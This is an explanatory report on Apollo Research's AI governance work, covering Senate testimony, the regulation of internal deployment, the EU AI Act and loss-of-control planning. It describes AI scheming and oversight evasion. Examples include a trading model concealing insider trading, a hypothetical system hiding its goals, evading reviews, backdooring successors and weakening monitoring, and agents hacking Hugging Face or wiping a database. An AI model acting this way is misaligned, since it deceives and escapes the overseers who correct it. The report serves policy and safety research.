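# Apollo Research's AI governance and policy program

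## Who are Apollo's governance team, and whom do they advise?

Apollo Research is an AI safety company that began in London in May 2023. Its researchers test the most capable general-purpose AI models for scheming, by which they mean an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo's small governance team uses their findings to advise governments and AI companies, mostly in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

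For the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo demonstrated scheming by having a language model play a stock trader at an invented firm. Under pressure to make money, the model traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. Apollo Research (2024) opened its first-year review with this demonstration. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes stronger evidence that followed. In 2024, Apollo's researchers showed that leading models could scheme in controlled settings, and in 2025 they worked with OpenAI to measure how well OpenAI's training curbed the behaviour. All of these situations were staged, so they show that a model can scheme but not how often one would do so in ordinary use.

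Why should a body that tests models also do policy work? In its founding announcement, Apollo Research argued that good tools for detecting deception would let it show lawmakers concrete failures. The other reason is particular to scheming. A model that can deceive its testers might conceal, say, a talent for cyber-attacks during a safety assessment, and so any law that relies on test results inherits the weakness of the tests. (Apollo also has a commercial interest here, since rules that demand outside testing create customers for outside testers.)

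Charlotte Stix leads the team as Chief Governance Officer. She previously oversaw €18 million of projects in the European Commission's robotics and AI unit, according to an old biography at DigiChina, a Stanford University project. She also coordinated the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI while doing doctoral research at Eindhoven (INFORMATIK 2021, *Charlotte Stix*). Matteo Pistillo, the senior researcher, is a lawyer who qualified in New York and the EU (Lawfare, *Matteo Pistillo*). He previously worked on commercial disputes at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb and held a Fulbright scholarship at Stanford Law School (FAS, *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*). Alejandro Ortega, an AI policy researcher, studied physics and philosophy at Bristol and did freelance research on nuclear power regulation and voluntary safety standards (SCAI, *Alejandro Ortega*, 2025). Apollo Research's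 staff page lists one more policy researcher, Annika Hallensleben.

Donors paid for much of the early work. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a grant of $2,178,700 in addition to its June 2023 support. On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had hosted it, to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Apollo Research (2026) gave growing demand as the reason and doubted that a non-profit could meet it. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y are funding a new product arm, which builds software to monitor AI coding agents. Donors still pay for part of the governance work.

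To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The board had only three seats at the time, so the only mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project.

### The advice, from 2023 to the present

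Apollo began advising governments in the weeks before the British summit. It published recommendations for the summit on 4 October 2023, and a week later two more for the Frontier AI Taskforce, a unit the British government had created that year to study advanced models. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* summarises these two as advice to prepare for a possible future as the regulator for AI safety, and to concentrate on national security and systemic risk. In November 2023 the government instead turned the Taskforce into an institute that tests models but does not regulate.

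Apollo Research submitted a fuller statement to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which had asked in December 2023 for comments on its tasks under President Biden's executive order on AI. Apollo began by defining an evaluation as any systematic measurement of an AI system's properties. Red-teaming is a search for a specific capability, and can show that the capability exists but not how likely it is to appear in normal use; benchmarking estimates that likelihood over a set range of inputs. A failed search is weak evidence that the capability is absent, because the experiment may be at fault. Apollo therefore wanted evaluators to examine a model's internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs, once the methods were good enough.

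The comment also gives an example of how such a test can mislead. In the stock-trading experiment, the model had a scratchpad to reason in before acting. This helped the researchers follow its rationale, but it might also have led the model to play a deceitful character. So they reran the experiment without the scratchpad and adjusted their interpretation. Policymakers who read only the headline result could not know that this check was necessary.

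The comment says red-teamers should be neither employed by the developer nor otherwise beholden to it, because developers who know the tests may tune a model to pass them without removing the danger. Apollo warned that even social ties could leak the methods, and cited the Boeing 737 MAX, where investigators found that the manufacturer had in effect done much of its own safety assurance. This standard is demanding for a company that now proposes to place its evaluators inside AI developers. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended the mandate behind the exercise.

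By June 2024 the team had boiled its submissions down to five positions, which it published in Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024):

1. Evaluations alone cannot assure that an AI system is safe, and need other layers of defence around them.
2. Developers should evaluate a system at every stage that bears on risk, including before they use it internally.
3. Governments should connect test results to records of later incidents, and drop the tests that turn out not to work.
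4. Outside evaluators should become a profession, with a code of conduct, eventual certification and someone to check the checkers.
5. Governments should use evaluations and the monitoring of capabilities to spot threats that call for international action.

Apollo, a company of evaluators, deserves credit for putting the limits of evaluation at the top of the list. The list is also very general, and much of the later work consists of making individual items usable.

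The *Overview* groups that later work into five workstreams. Two produced the team's best-known publications, a 2025 report on AI that companies use internally and the *Loss of Control Playbook*. A third covers how test results should trigger action. One of its papers concerns "precursory capabilities", the smaller components that make up a dangerous capability. If companies told selected government bodies when these components appeared, officials would have some warning before the whole capability arrived, and the companies could keep their secrets. A companion paper proposes using the same components as finer tripwires in companies' own safety policies. Another paper proposes an incident regime for AI, modeled on those in nuclear power, aviation and biosafety.

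The workstream on government procurement is the most focused on the United States. The team recommends that the US defence department and intelligence agencies add tests for scheming to the checks they already run on what they buy. It argues that a model with hidden aims is neither reliable nor governable, and defence officials already want both qualities. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the annual defence bill. This approach is shrewd because it appeals to concerns about faulty equipment among officials who may care little for AI safety as a cause. The last workstream consists of briefings, demonstrations and advice on request.

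### The laws and institutes behind the advice

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is its general law on artificial intelligence. Since August 2025, the Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models have heavier duties and must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act empowers the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to enforce these duties with fines from August 2026.

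Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show those providers how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects employees who are whistleblowers. Its stricter requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

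Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute, which the government founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set it up without statutory powers, so it has depended on companies' willingness to share their models. It was still testing frontier models under its new name in September 2026, when *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) discussed an incident in which AI agents created fake human identities during one of the institute's evaluations.

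Its American counterpart, part of NIST, also began as an AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI has worked with developers through voluntary agreements. The White House kept to the voluntary approach in autumn 2026, when several heads of leading AI companies signed up to the testing regime in its "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

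### How the team reaches governments

Apollo Research said in a 2024 job advertisement, *EU Policy Researcher*, that most of its governance work was not public and went directly to decision-makers. The team gives briefings, written advice and private demonstrations of how models behave in tests.

By mid-2024, Apollo Research said it had met people at the EU AI Office, the British institute, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the UN's advisory body on AI. The *Overview* later gives a longer list, mostly from the US government: CAISI, the State Department, officers from several intelligence agencies, and staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It also includes the Korean and French institutes and members of both Houses of the British Parliament.

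Stix's team spoke at events around the Paris AI Action Summit and at the UN's AI for Good Summit. It also published an op-ed in *TIME* with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on secrecy about internal AI use, and another in *Lawfare* on defence testing.

Nearly all of these accounts come from Apollo itself, though outside records occasionally confirm one. For example, the Singapore government's conference page for SCAI lists Ortega as a contributor in April 2025. But meeting with officials does not establish influence, and Apollo names no statute when it says that its work on evaluations has informed legislation on both sides of the Atlantic. This report therefore treats influence as documented only where a law, an official paper or a company's action cites Apollo's work or records its input. Similar ideas that appear at about the same time do not count, because many people in this small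 field were reading the same papers and attending the same conferences. For instance, the British institute's change of name in 2025 came with a sharper focus on national security, much as Apollo had advised in 2023, but the similarity does not show whether anyone in government acted on that advice. The comment to NIST is slightly better evidence because it appears on the agency's own website, but that shows only that NIST received it.

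### The Senate testimony of September 2026

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive and co-founder, made the team's most public contact with government when he testified on 30 September 2026 before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. The committee's official record, *Rogue AI* (2026), lists him as a witness. The hearing responded to an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that another witness, Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR, put the number of agents involved at about 700.

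Hobbhahn argued that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse as the models improve. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment. Developers also look for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, but that text is becoming harder to read. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far off models were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", explaining that researchers had already seen reasoning in one OpenAI model that was partly not in English and not fully intelligible. He admitted that nobody has a reliable remedy, and called the option of training other models to translate "very brittle".

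Hobbhahn's own account, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), adds figures on the pace of progress. When tasked with speeding up the code that trains a small model, Anthropic's Claude achieved a threefold gain in May 2025 and a 52-fold gain in April 2026. These figures show that capability is rising but don't show that detection is failing. The unreadable reasoning is more direct evidence of that, even though the example he gave the senators came from a single model.

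He asked Congress for four things, which LaCasse sets out most completely:

1. Developers should admit qualified independent researchers with the access of employees, to test alignment throughout development ("embedded evaluations").
2. They should have monitoring and controls in place that prevent harm.
3. They should keep models' chains of thought readable by humans.
4. The training of AI should become a predictable engineering science like any other.

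The first three are concrete enough to write into law, but the last is more an aspiration than a rule, and it is hard to see how a statute would enforce it.

Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that restraint would give China an advantage, while Gallego doubted that Beijing would let agents run loose in a society it controls so tightly. Kokotajlo, Apollo's mission director, also testified and called for compulsory disclosure of incident logs. The bill that came out of that week, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents are responsible for hacking. The law professor Paul Ohm had focused on liability, which is not among Hobbhahn's four steps. Apollo's input is therefore on the official record but not yet in a bill. The first step moved ahead by private agreement instead. On 16 November 2026,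 Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

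## Should AI that is used only inside its developer be regulated?

The agreement with OpenAI came nineteen months after Apollo's governance team first explained at length why outsiders should care what happens inside AI companies. Safety tests usually take place just before a company releases a model, because release could expose customers to harm. By then the company's own staff may have used the model for months, perhaps to help build its successor.

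*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. This may last a few weeks or the system's whole working life. The paper's argument covers only the most advanced systems with broad capabilities, since small specialised tools rarely pose severe risks.

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, and it could pursue unintended goals while staff were using it. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use, and disclose how they handle the risks. Apollo's report, published that April, cites this essay and agrees with most of it. But METR holds that the public has a right to know what is going on, whereas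 Stix and colleagues would inform selected staff and government agencies and give the public only an outline, partly to avoid speeding up the race between companies. Apollo's report adds a detailed account of how the harm would come about, a survey of the law, and a plan for offices and documents inside the companies.

### Why a company might keep its best system to itself

Researchers who can improve frontier models are scarce and expensive. A company that automated their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and Stix and colleagues expect that gain to be worth far more than the income from selling access to models. Rivals can also learn from a released model. If the first company to reach human-level AI takes most of the market, the leader has reason to hide how far ahead it is.

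The team admits that in 2025 there was little evidence that companies would stop releasing their models. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before release. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, had announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product, which implies that it will keep everything it builds before then internal. In early 2026, evaluators at METR estimated that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites this estimate in its May 2026 revision. Companies were still releasing their best work fairly quickly at that point. But two months is ample time for a model to write code for its successor, so the case for oversight doesn't depend on companies stopping releases altogether.

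### Two routes to disaster

In the scenario closest to Apollo's technical work, the company loses control of its own system. The chain runs as follows:

1. Training leaves a system with goals its developers did not intend, because they rewarded the wrong behaviour or because good behaviour in training did not carry over to real use.
2. The system hides those goals, since revealing them would lead the developers to correct it.
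3. The developers set it to work on AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, say, and they reward this success with more computing power and less supervision.
4. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow the work down. The system quietly gets round one of them, produces a better result, and training reinforces the evasion along with the result.
5. It now writes code and prepares data for its successors. It can plant flaws and back doors in them and weaken the monitoring that might reveal the damage, so the misalignment passes to the next generation.
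6. Copies of the system run throughout the company by the time anyone notices, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

Faster progress makes every step harder to catch. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, so that a year from now a developer could match today's performance with a third of the training computation. They then suppose that an AI researcher triples this rate, which they take to mean a ninefold improvement each year. At that rate, an ordinary year's progress would take six months, since 9^(1/2) = 3.

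The ninefold figure is too low for a tripling of speed. At the ordinary rate of threefold a year, a ninefold improvement is two years of progress (3 × 3), so it represents a doubling of speed. Tripling the speed would yield a 27-fold improvement each year and deliver an ordinary year's progress in four months. It is more doubtful that the acceleration would continue, because AI researchers would still have to run experiments on a limited supply of chips.

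Some links in the chain are better supported than others. Researchers have observed scheming in controlled settings, though the team itself describes some of it as incompetent. The claim that capable systems will tend to seek resources and resist interference, whatever their final goals, is a hypothesis. The team's only support for the handover to successors is an imagined case. Precaution can still be reasonable, since the last step may be irreversible, but a legislator can't use the chain to judge how likely the outcome is.

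The other scenario does not require a misaligned model. A company speeds up its research through better software alone, so outsiders see no surge in purchases of chips or electricity. It gains an AI workforce that it can copy at will and that cannot strike, and it begins to outcompete ordinary firms while regulators are still gathering facts. Governments come to rely on its systems for military and intelligence work. By then the company has unelected political power, even if no one planned it.

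Someone might also plan a coup. Coups ordinarily need many accomplices, any of whom may refuse or talk. An executive with sole control of the best AI system would need far fewer, and could exploit hidden loyalties in systems already sold to the armed forces or hack into automated weapons. The team perceptively notes that a company that fears leaks to competitors has an innocent reason to restrict a new model to a handful of people, and that this restriction makes such an abuse possible. Its claim that outsiders would see nothing is weaker, because it holds only if software progress does not require much new hardware, which is still disputed.

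### What Apollo would have companies do

Stix and colleagues looked for American industries in which a firm may handle a dangerous product before marketing it, but only under official oversight. A laboratory that wants to possess the Ebola virus must first register with the federal health department and submit plans for security, biosafety and incidents. A firm doing research on a small quantity of a new chemical must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may be exposed. To test-market the chemical, it must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity and number of people who will receive it. New pesticides need an experimental permit, which depends on earlier toxicity results.

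These precedents show that a state can regulate possession and research, which counters the objection that what a company does on its own premises is its own business. They are a weaker guide to how to regulate AI, because officials already know what Ebola does but would have to find out what a new model can do through tests in which it might behave deceptively.

The team derives five recommendations from this survey. Two new bodies would do most of the work: an Internal Deployment Team drawn from company staff, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board that makes the final decisions.

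1. **Wider safety policies.** Companies extend their published frontier safety policies to internal use. The staff team tests each system for scheming, and for its ability to escape control, before colleagues may use it. Certain results act as tripwires for safeguards to which the company has already committed itself.
2. **Internal usage policies.** The board lays down who may use the system and for what. Security researchers might have full access and the sales department none. The rules also cover other AI systems, which may become the main users.
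3. **An oversight framework.** This document gives the board its powers. It can review daily usage, audit permissions, call in outside experts and refuse deployment, while software logs activity and locks out anyone who breaks the rules.
4. **Targeted transparency.** The board shares test results, usage policies and a description of the system's capabilities with staff who use it and, where national security is at stake, with a government agency.
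5. **Disaster resilience plans.** Companies and governments agree in advance who does what in an emergency. An agency holds the plan, and an incident triggers it when it undermines the company's written argument that the system is safe.

The team also calls for "coup evaluations" to test whether a model would help someone seize power, but leaves their design to later research.

The proposal is much milder than its precedents, since AI companies would write their own rules and appoint their own board, whereas biologists need a certificate from the state. The team says it focused on companies just to keep the report's scope manageable, and that governments may need to intervene later. It also concedes that a company can override or disband its board, citing OpenAI's past, and suggests that officials might eventually fill its seats. Governments could offer companies energy, physical security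 or faster permits as an incentive to cooperate.

A more basic problem is that the tripwires bring burdensome safeguards into force only when a test result calls for them, so a model that hid its abilities would leave them switched off. Control evaluations partly address this, because they assume the model is hostile and check whether the safeguards would still hold. Targeted transparency also has a gap, since sharing secrets with one agency offers little protection against a power grab involving officials. METR's preference for openness looks sounder here. Apollo has since made a more public argument for transparency in its *TIME* op-ed with Bengio, *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*.

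### Does the EU AI Act already apply?

If existing law covered internal use, Europe would not have to wait for companies to act voluntarily. Pistillo makes the strongest case he can that the AI Act covers it, weighs the objections, and concludes that the question is still open.

When a company places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including development before release. It is unclear how these duties apply during development. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) noted that the AI Office had promised to clarify this, but that the official guidelines contain no significant explanation. The question of regulation is harder for a model that the company never releases.

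Article 2(1) defines the Act's scope, and Pistillo finds four phrases in it that could cover AI systems used internally. The assessments in the last column are based partly on his own doubts.

| Words of Article 2(1) | Internal use they might cover | Strength of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| "putting into service" | A developer supplies a system for its own use in the EU | Strong: the Act's definition mentions "own use" |
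| "placing on the market" | A developer makes a system available in the EU for its own business | Weak: it strains the ordinary meaning and nearly erases the difference from "putting into service" |
| "deployers" in the EU | Staff in the EU use their employer's own system | Fairly strong: a deployer is anyone using a system under its authority |
| "output" used in the EU | A system abroad produces research that EU staff then use | Contestable: one European office could bring a system on another continent under the Act |

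Three of these readings depend on someone in the EU using the system, so a company could avoid them by denying its European staff access. The output reading would still cover the company, but only if those staff kept using the system's output.

These readings would also achieve little for the effort. They concern AI *systems*, meaning a model together with the tools and permissions that let it act, and the Act's demanding rules for systems apply to listed high-risk uses, which do not include automated AI research. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives policing, education, employment and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses, and reports that the EU has postponed the rules for them until December 2027. The duties that matter for Apollo's scenarios, to evaluate and reduce systemic risk, fall on providers of general-purpose *models*, and Article 2(1) covers models only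 once a provider places them on the market.

Pistillo argues that the Act covers internal use by citing Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo reasons that nearly every serious internal use would qualify, since a model needs tools and permissions to do useful research. He adds that it would be perverse for the Act to regulate weak models inside a company's systems and exempt the strongest.

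This step in the argument is the most ingenious but also the most vulnerable. The same recital then exempts, "in any case", a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but leaves it out of his argument. The words "in any case" suggest that the exemption overrides the rule he relies on, and he can hardly treat that rule as decisive while dismissing the exemption as an aside.

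The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, which Pistillo cites in support. But the Commission's *General FAQ* limits this to internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

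On that reading, a company that uses a model to develop its next commercial product might well be covered, because it could not offer the product without the research. A company that won't have a product to sell for years would have a much better defence. The Commission's position is therefore weakest in the case that worries Apollo most, a powerful system used only inside its developer.

Two exceptions for research raise further problems. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company has "specifically developed" and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that the words "specifically" and "sole" make the exception narrow, which is convincing for a general-purpose model that also drafts contracts and answers customers. The argument is less convincing for a model trained only to do AI research. For such a model, he argues that research aimed at better products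 is not "scientific". He borrows this distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats laboratory work on less than a tonne a year more leniently than product development. Under this distinction, training a small model to be deceptive in order to study deception would be scientific research, while finding ways to make better use of graphics chips would be product development.

The distinction is sensible, but courts don't have to take it from chemicals law. The EU's data protection regulation describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, which would suit AI companies far better. Pistillo acknowledges this parallel, and also that scale is a poor test of what counts as research, since some physics research needs the Large Hadron Collider. The European Commission says stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance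 on how the research exemptions work.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places AI on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo replies that this exclusion protects work done *on* a model and ends once staff put the model to use. His reading is consistent with the text, but he assumes that internal use counts as putting a model into service, which is what he has to prove. If it does not count, everything a company does with an unreleased model happens before either event, and the exclusion covers all of it.

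The Act is therefore an uncertain basis for regulating internal use, and an amendment that explicitly mentioned such use would be better than even the most ingenious interpretation of the current text. In 2025, Stix and colleagues also declined to advocate a creative interpretation of existing laws.

### Early warning before release

Even with a clear legal duty, officials would need to know when an unreleased model was becoming dangerous. The team addresses this need with its work on precursory capabilities, which are the components of dangerous capabilities. According to Apollo Research, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* sorts these components into zones so that bodies such as the British institute and CAISI could follow a model's progress.

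An invented example about automated AI research shows how this could work. The complete capability is set where Anthropic's safety policy has drawn the line, at a model that can fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. The zones are ordered by how close they lie to that capability. The outer zone could be writing training code to order, the middle zone running an experiment for several days without help, and the inner zone deciding from the results what to try next. If a company found that its unreleased model had mastered the multi-day experiment, it would report "middle zone" to the British institute without revealing its methods. Officials would then know that the main thing missing was judgement about what to try, and they could prepare tests and safeguards before it appeared. If the company reported only at release, they might learn of the capability after the model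 had spent months using it.

The team's companion paper, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, uses the same components as tripwires inside companies. In the example, the outer zone might require the company to log every change the model makes to its code. In the middle zone, an engineer would have to approve each change, and in the inner zone, the model would do no research until it had passed a control evaluation. Safeguards would then tighten gradually, whereas a single threshold takes a company from few safeguards to the full set at once.

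The scheme depends on capabilities appearing in a recognisable order. But a single training run might produce several components at once, or a model might achieve the same result in a way nobody had listed. Officials would also rely on companies to report honestly, and on models not to hide what they can do.

### Where the legal duties came from

California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models, while the AI Act is vague about internal use. The EU's Code of Practice addresses it indirectly. As Pistillo shows, signatories must treat the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. In their report on each model, they must describe how they have used it, including to develop or oversee other models, and outline any plans to use AI to develop it further over the next six months. These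 duties apply only to models that the Act covers, so it is uncertain whether they apply to models used only internally.

The resemblance to Apollo's proposals is obvious, but the dates are evidence against attributing it simply to Apollo's influence. Stix and colleagues quote a draft of the Code that already listed automated AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, so that clause can't have originated in their report. Legislators also already had language for regulating internal use. Several bills introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024 expressly covered AI systems for "internal use", and Colorado's 2024 AI law defines deploying a high-risk system simply as using it. In October 2024, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to test whether AI models could automate the development of other models.

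SB 53 is a more plausible candidate for Apollo's influence. It was still a bill when Apollo's report appeared, and the report cited it only for its whistleblower protections. Five months later it became law with the clause on internal use. The timing means Apollo could have influenced the clause, but doesn't show that it did. Apollo's general claim to have informed legislation concerns its work on evaluations, not internal deployment. Pistillo, who had good reason to mention a success, cites the Californian clause only as a sign of growing attention to the subject. Apollo's influence on these duties is therefore undocumented, and METR, which published its argument three months earlier, could point to the same resemblance.

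## How could governments prepare for a loss of control over AI?

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both expect companies to deal with loss of control, but experts and officials disagree on what the term covers. The Code describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a live database after its user told it to change nothing. That could be a loss of control under the Code's wording, but not under the report's definition, because people easily took back control.

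Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to settle what "loss of control" means in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Apollo published that November. They worry that people will stop taking the term seriously if officials apply it to every misbehaving agent, and that officials may miss the early signs of a real emergency if nobody can say what the term means. Other industries offered little help because they use it for different things, such as a plane leaving its flight path, a missing radioactive source or a leak of personal data.

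### Three degrees of loss of control

The team went through 130 papers and reports and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only twelve were specific enough to estimate the cost of the damage. The team wanted to rank these by severity, meaning how many people are harmed and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop once it begins.

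| Degree | Severity | Persistence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, costing less than about $1.4 billion | Easy to stop at little or no cost | Replit's agent wipes a database |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Hard to stop, and perhaps very costly, but possible | A cybersecurity AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl |
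| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible, such as human extinction | Impossible to stop | An AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors |

The Bounded example is a scenario imagined by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. The Strict one comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, now Apollo's mission director, and others. Of the twelve scenarios, eight are Bounded, four are Strict and none is a Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that scholars do not mean small failures when they write about loss of control, so they exclude Deviations from the term. The inference is weak, because they had searched for works on the implications of future AI, whose writers have little reason to discuss a lost database. The definition also leaves out events that officials should study for warning signs. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example,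 would count as a Deviation unless it cost more than $1.4 billion. The team concedes that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine".

The $1.4 billion threshold is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyber-attack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. But the same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for cyber-attacks on physical infrastructure. An AI failure that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would far exceed that lower threshold and still be classed as a Deviation.

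Money causes more trouble higher up. The team plotted the scenarios on a logarithmic scale, with $550 trillion at 100 points:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

The lower border falls at 62 points. Because persistence is hard to price, the team used the same cost estimate for both axes, so every scenario lies on a diagonal line and the second axis adds no information. They argue that longer-lasting harms usually cost more, and leave the exceptions to future research. But those exceptions are the reason to have two scales, since a severe blackout can be over in a day and a hidden back door that does little damage may be almost impossible to remove.

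The Bounded category is also too wide for planning. It includes both an email assistant that makes Americans more anxious, at a cost of about $6 billion a year, and a pandemic that kills at least two billion people, whose lives the team values at $50,000 each. Stix and colleagues call their borders approximate and expect others to subdivide this category. A more serious problem is that the team left out, as too uncertain, a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses control over what happens. That may be the purest case of lost control, and a scale based on economic damage could miss it entirely if the economy kept growing.

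Officials also cannot use the degrees to manage an emergency, since nobody knows the total damage while the event is unfolding. Four months before the *Playbook*, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warned that no clear thresholds exist for starting an emergency response. The study, written for the research organisation RAND, covers detection, escalation and containment. It recommends that governments agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and that developers practise alerting the right people and prepare containment measures that work quickly. Containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

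The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale that officials could use during an incident. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats, and tracks seven kinds of behaviour, including scheming, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without authorisation. Level 1 means that researchers have seen such behaviour only in experiments. At Level 2 isolated incidents occur in real use, and at Level 5 control has broken down and corrections no longer work. The Replit incident would probably belong at Level 2. However, the description of Level 4 includes "the occurrence of measurable harm" and doesn't make clear whether such harm is enough by itself. If it is, one deleted database would move the incident to Level 4. Even so, these levels would be more useful to a duty officer than Apollo's degrees of loss of control, which are better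 suited to drafting laws.

### How society becomes vulnerable

Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to become steadily more capable, including in ways that would help them escape control. A more capable system is more valuable to its owner if it has wider access and can do more without approval. Companies and armed forces will therefore give such systems wider access in more sensitive places, and those that hold back will fear falling behind. A system might also widen its own access by exploiting a security flaw. At some point a system will have, or be able to get, everything it needs to cause a Bounded or Strict loss of control. The team calls this a "state of vulnerability" and compares it to sitting on a powder keg.

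A loss of control then needs only a trigger, which could be misalignment or what the team calls a "pure malfunction", a fault in a system whose goals are sound. For example, when users asked early GPT models about the rare string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Solving alignment would not prevent such faults, and nobody can prove in advance that a complex system will never have one. The team concludes that governments should act as though a loss of control is coming and keep it "suspended" with several layers of safeguards. They say that each change to a system or its use creates another chance of losing control.

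It is safe to predict that some malfunction will occur. The prediction that it will be disastrous follows largely from the definition of a state of vulnerability, in which a malfunction is enough to cause a disaster. The SolidGoldMagikarp fault was harmless. How often a fault turns into a disaster matters a great deal, and the team deliberately gives no probabilities. Suppose each deployment independently had a 1% chance of causing a loss of control. After 100 deployments, the chance of at least one loss of control would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the chance were 0.01% per deployment, the total would be about 1%. The dice metaphor fits both cases, but a government would want to spend very different amounts on them.

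### Three levers that work today

The obvious way to prevent all this is to watch for dangerous capabilities. Stix and colleagues think that approach is not ready, because experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and at what level they become dangerous. They would have governments and companies control a system's surroundings instead, using three levers:

- **Deployment context** is the system's job together with the place where it does it. Transcribing old documents for an army is a different context from helping it choose targets.
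- **Affordances** are what the system can reach, such as the internet, a mail server or a control panel.
- **Permissions** are what it may do with the things it can reach. An agent might be able to read a social media site but not to post on it.

The team identifies critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings. It would rule out some uses entirely, such as giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons. In its worked example, an email assistant loses internet access and permission to delete messages because it can do its job without either.

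In a hypothetical case with higher stakes, a regional power-grid operator wants an AI agent to forecast demand and decide which power stations should run.

The operator first considers the deployment context. The agent could summarise old maintenance reports at little risk, but scheduling power stations is high-stakes. Engineers trace how a mistake might spread: the agent schedules too little power, parts of the grid disconnect to prevent damage, and water pumps and hospitals lose power. A neighbouring operator's AI might react to the shortage and make it worse. The operator decides to use the agent only for the next day's schedule, which leaves time to catch errors.

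The operator then limits the agent's affordances to what its task requires. It gives the agent copies of weather forecasts, demand records and a list of available power stations, but no access to the internet, email or the switches that cut power to a district.

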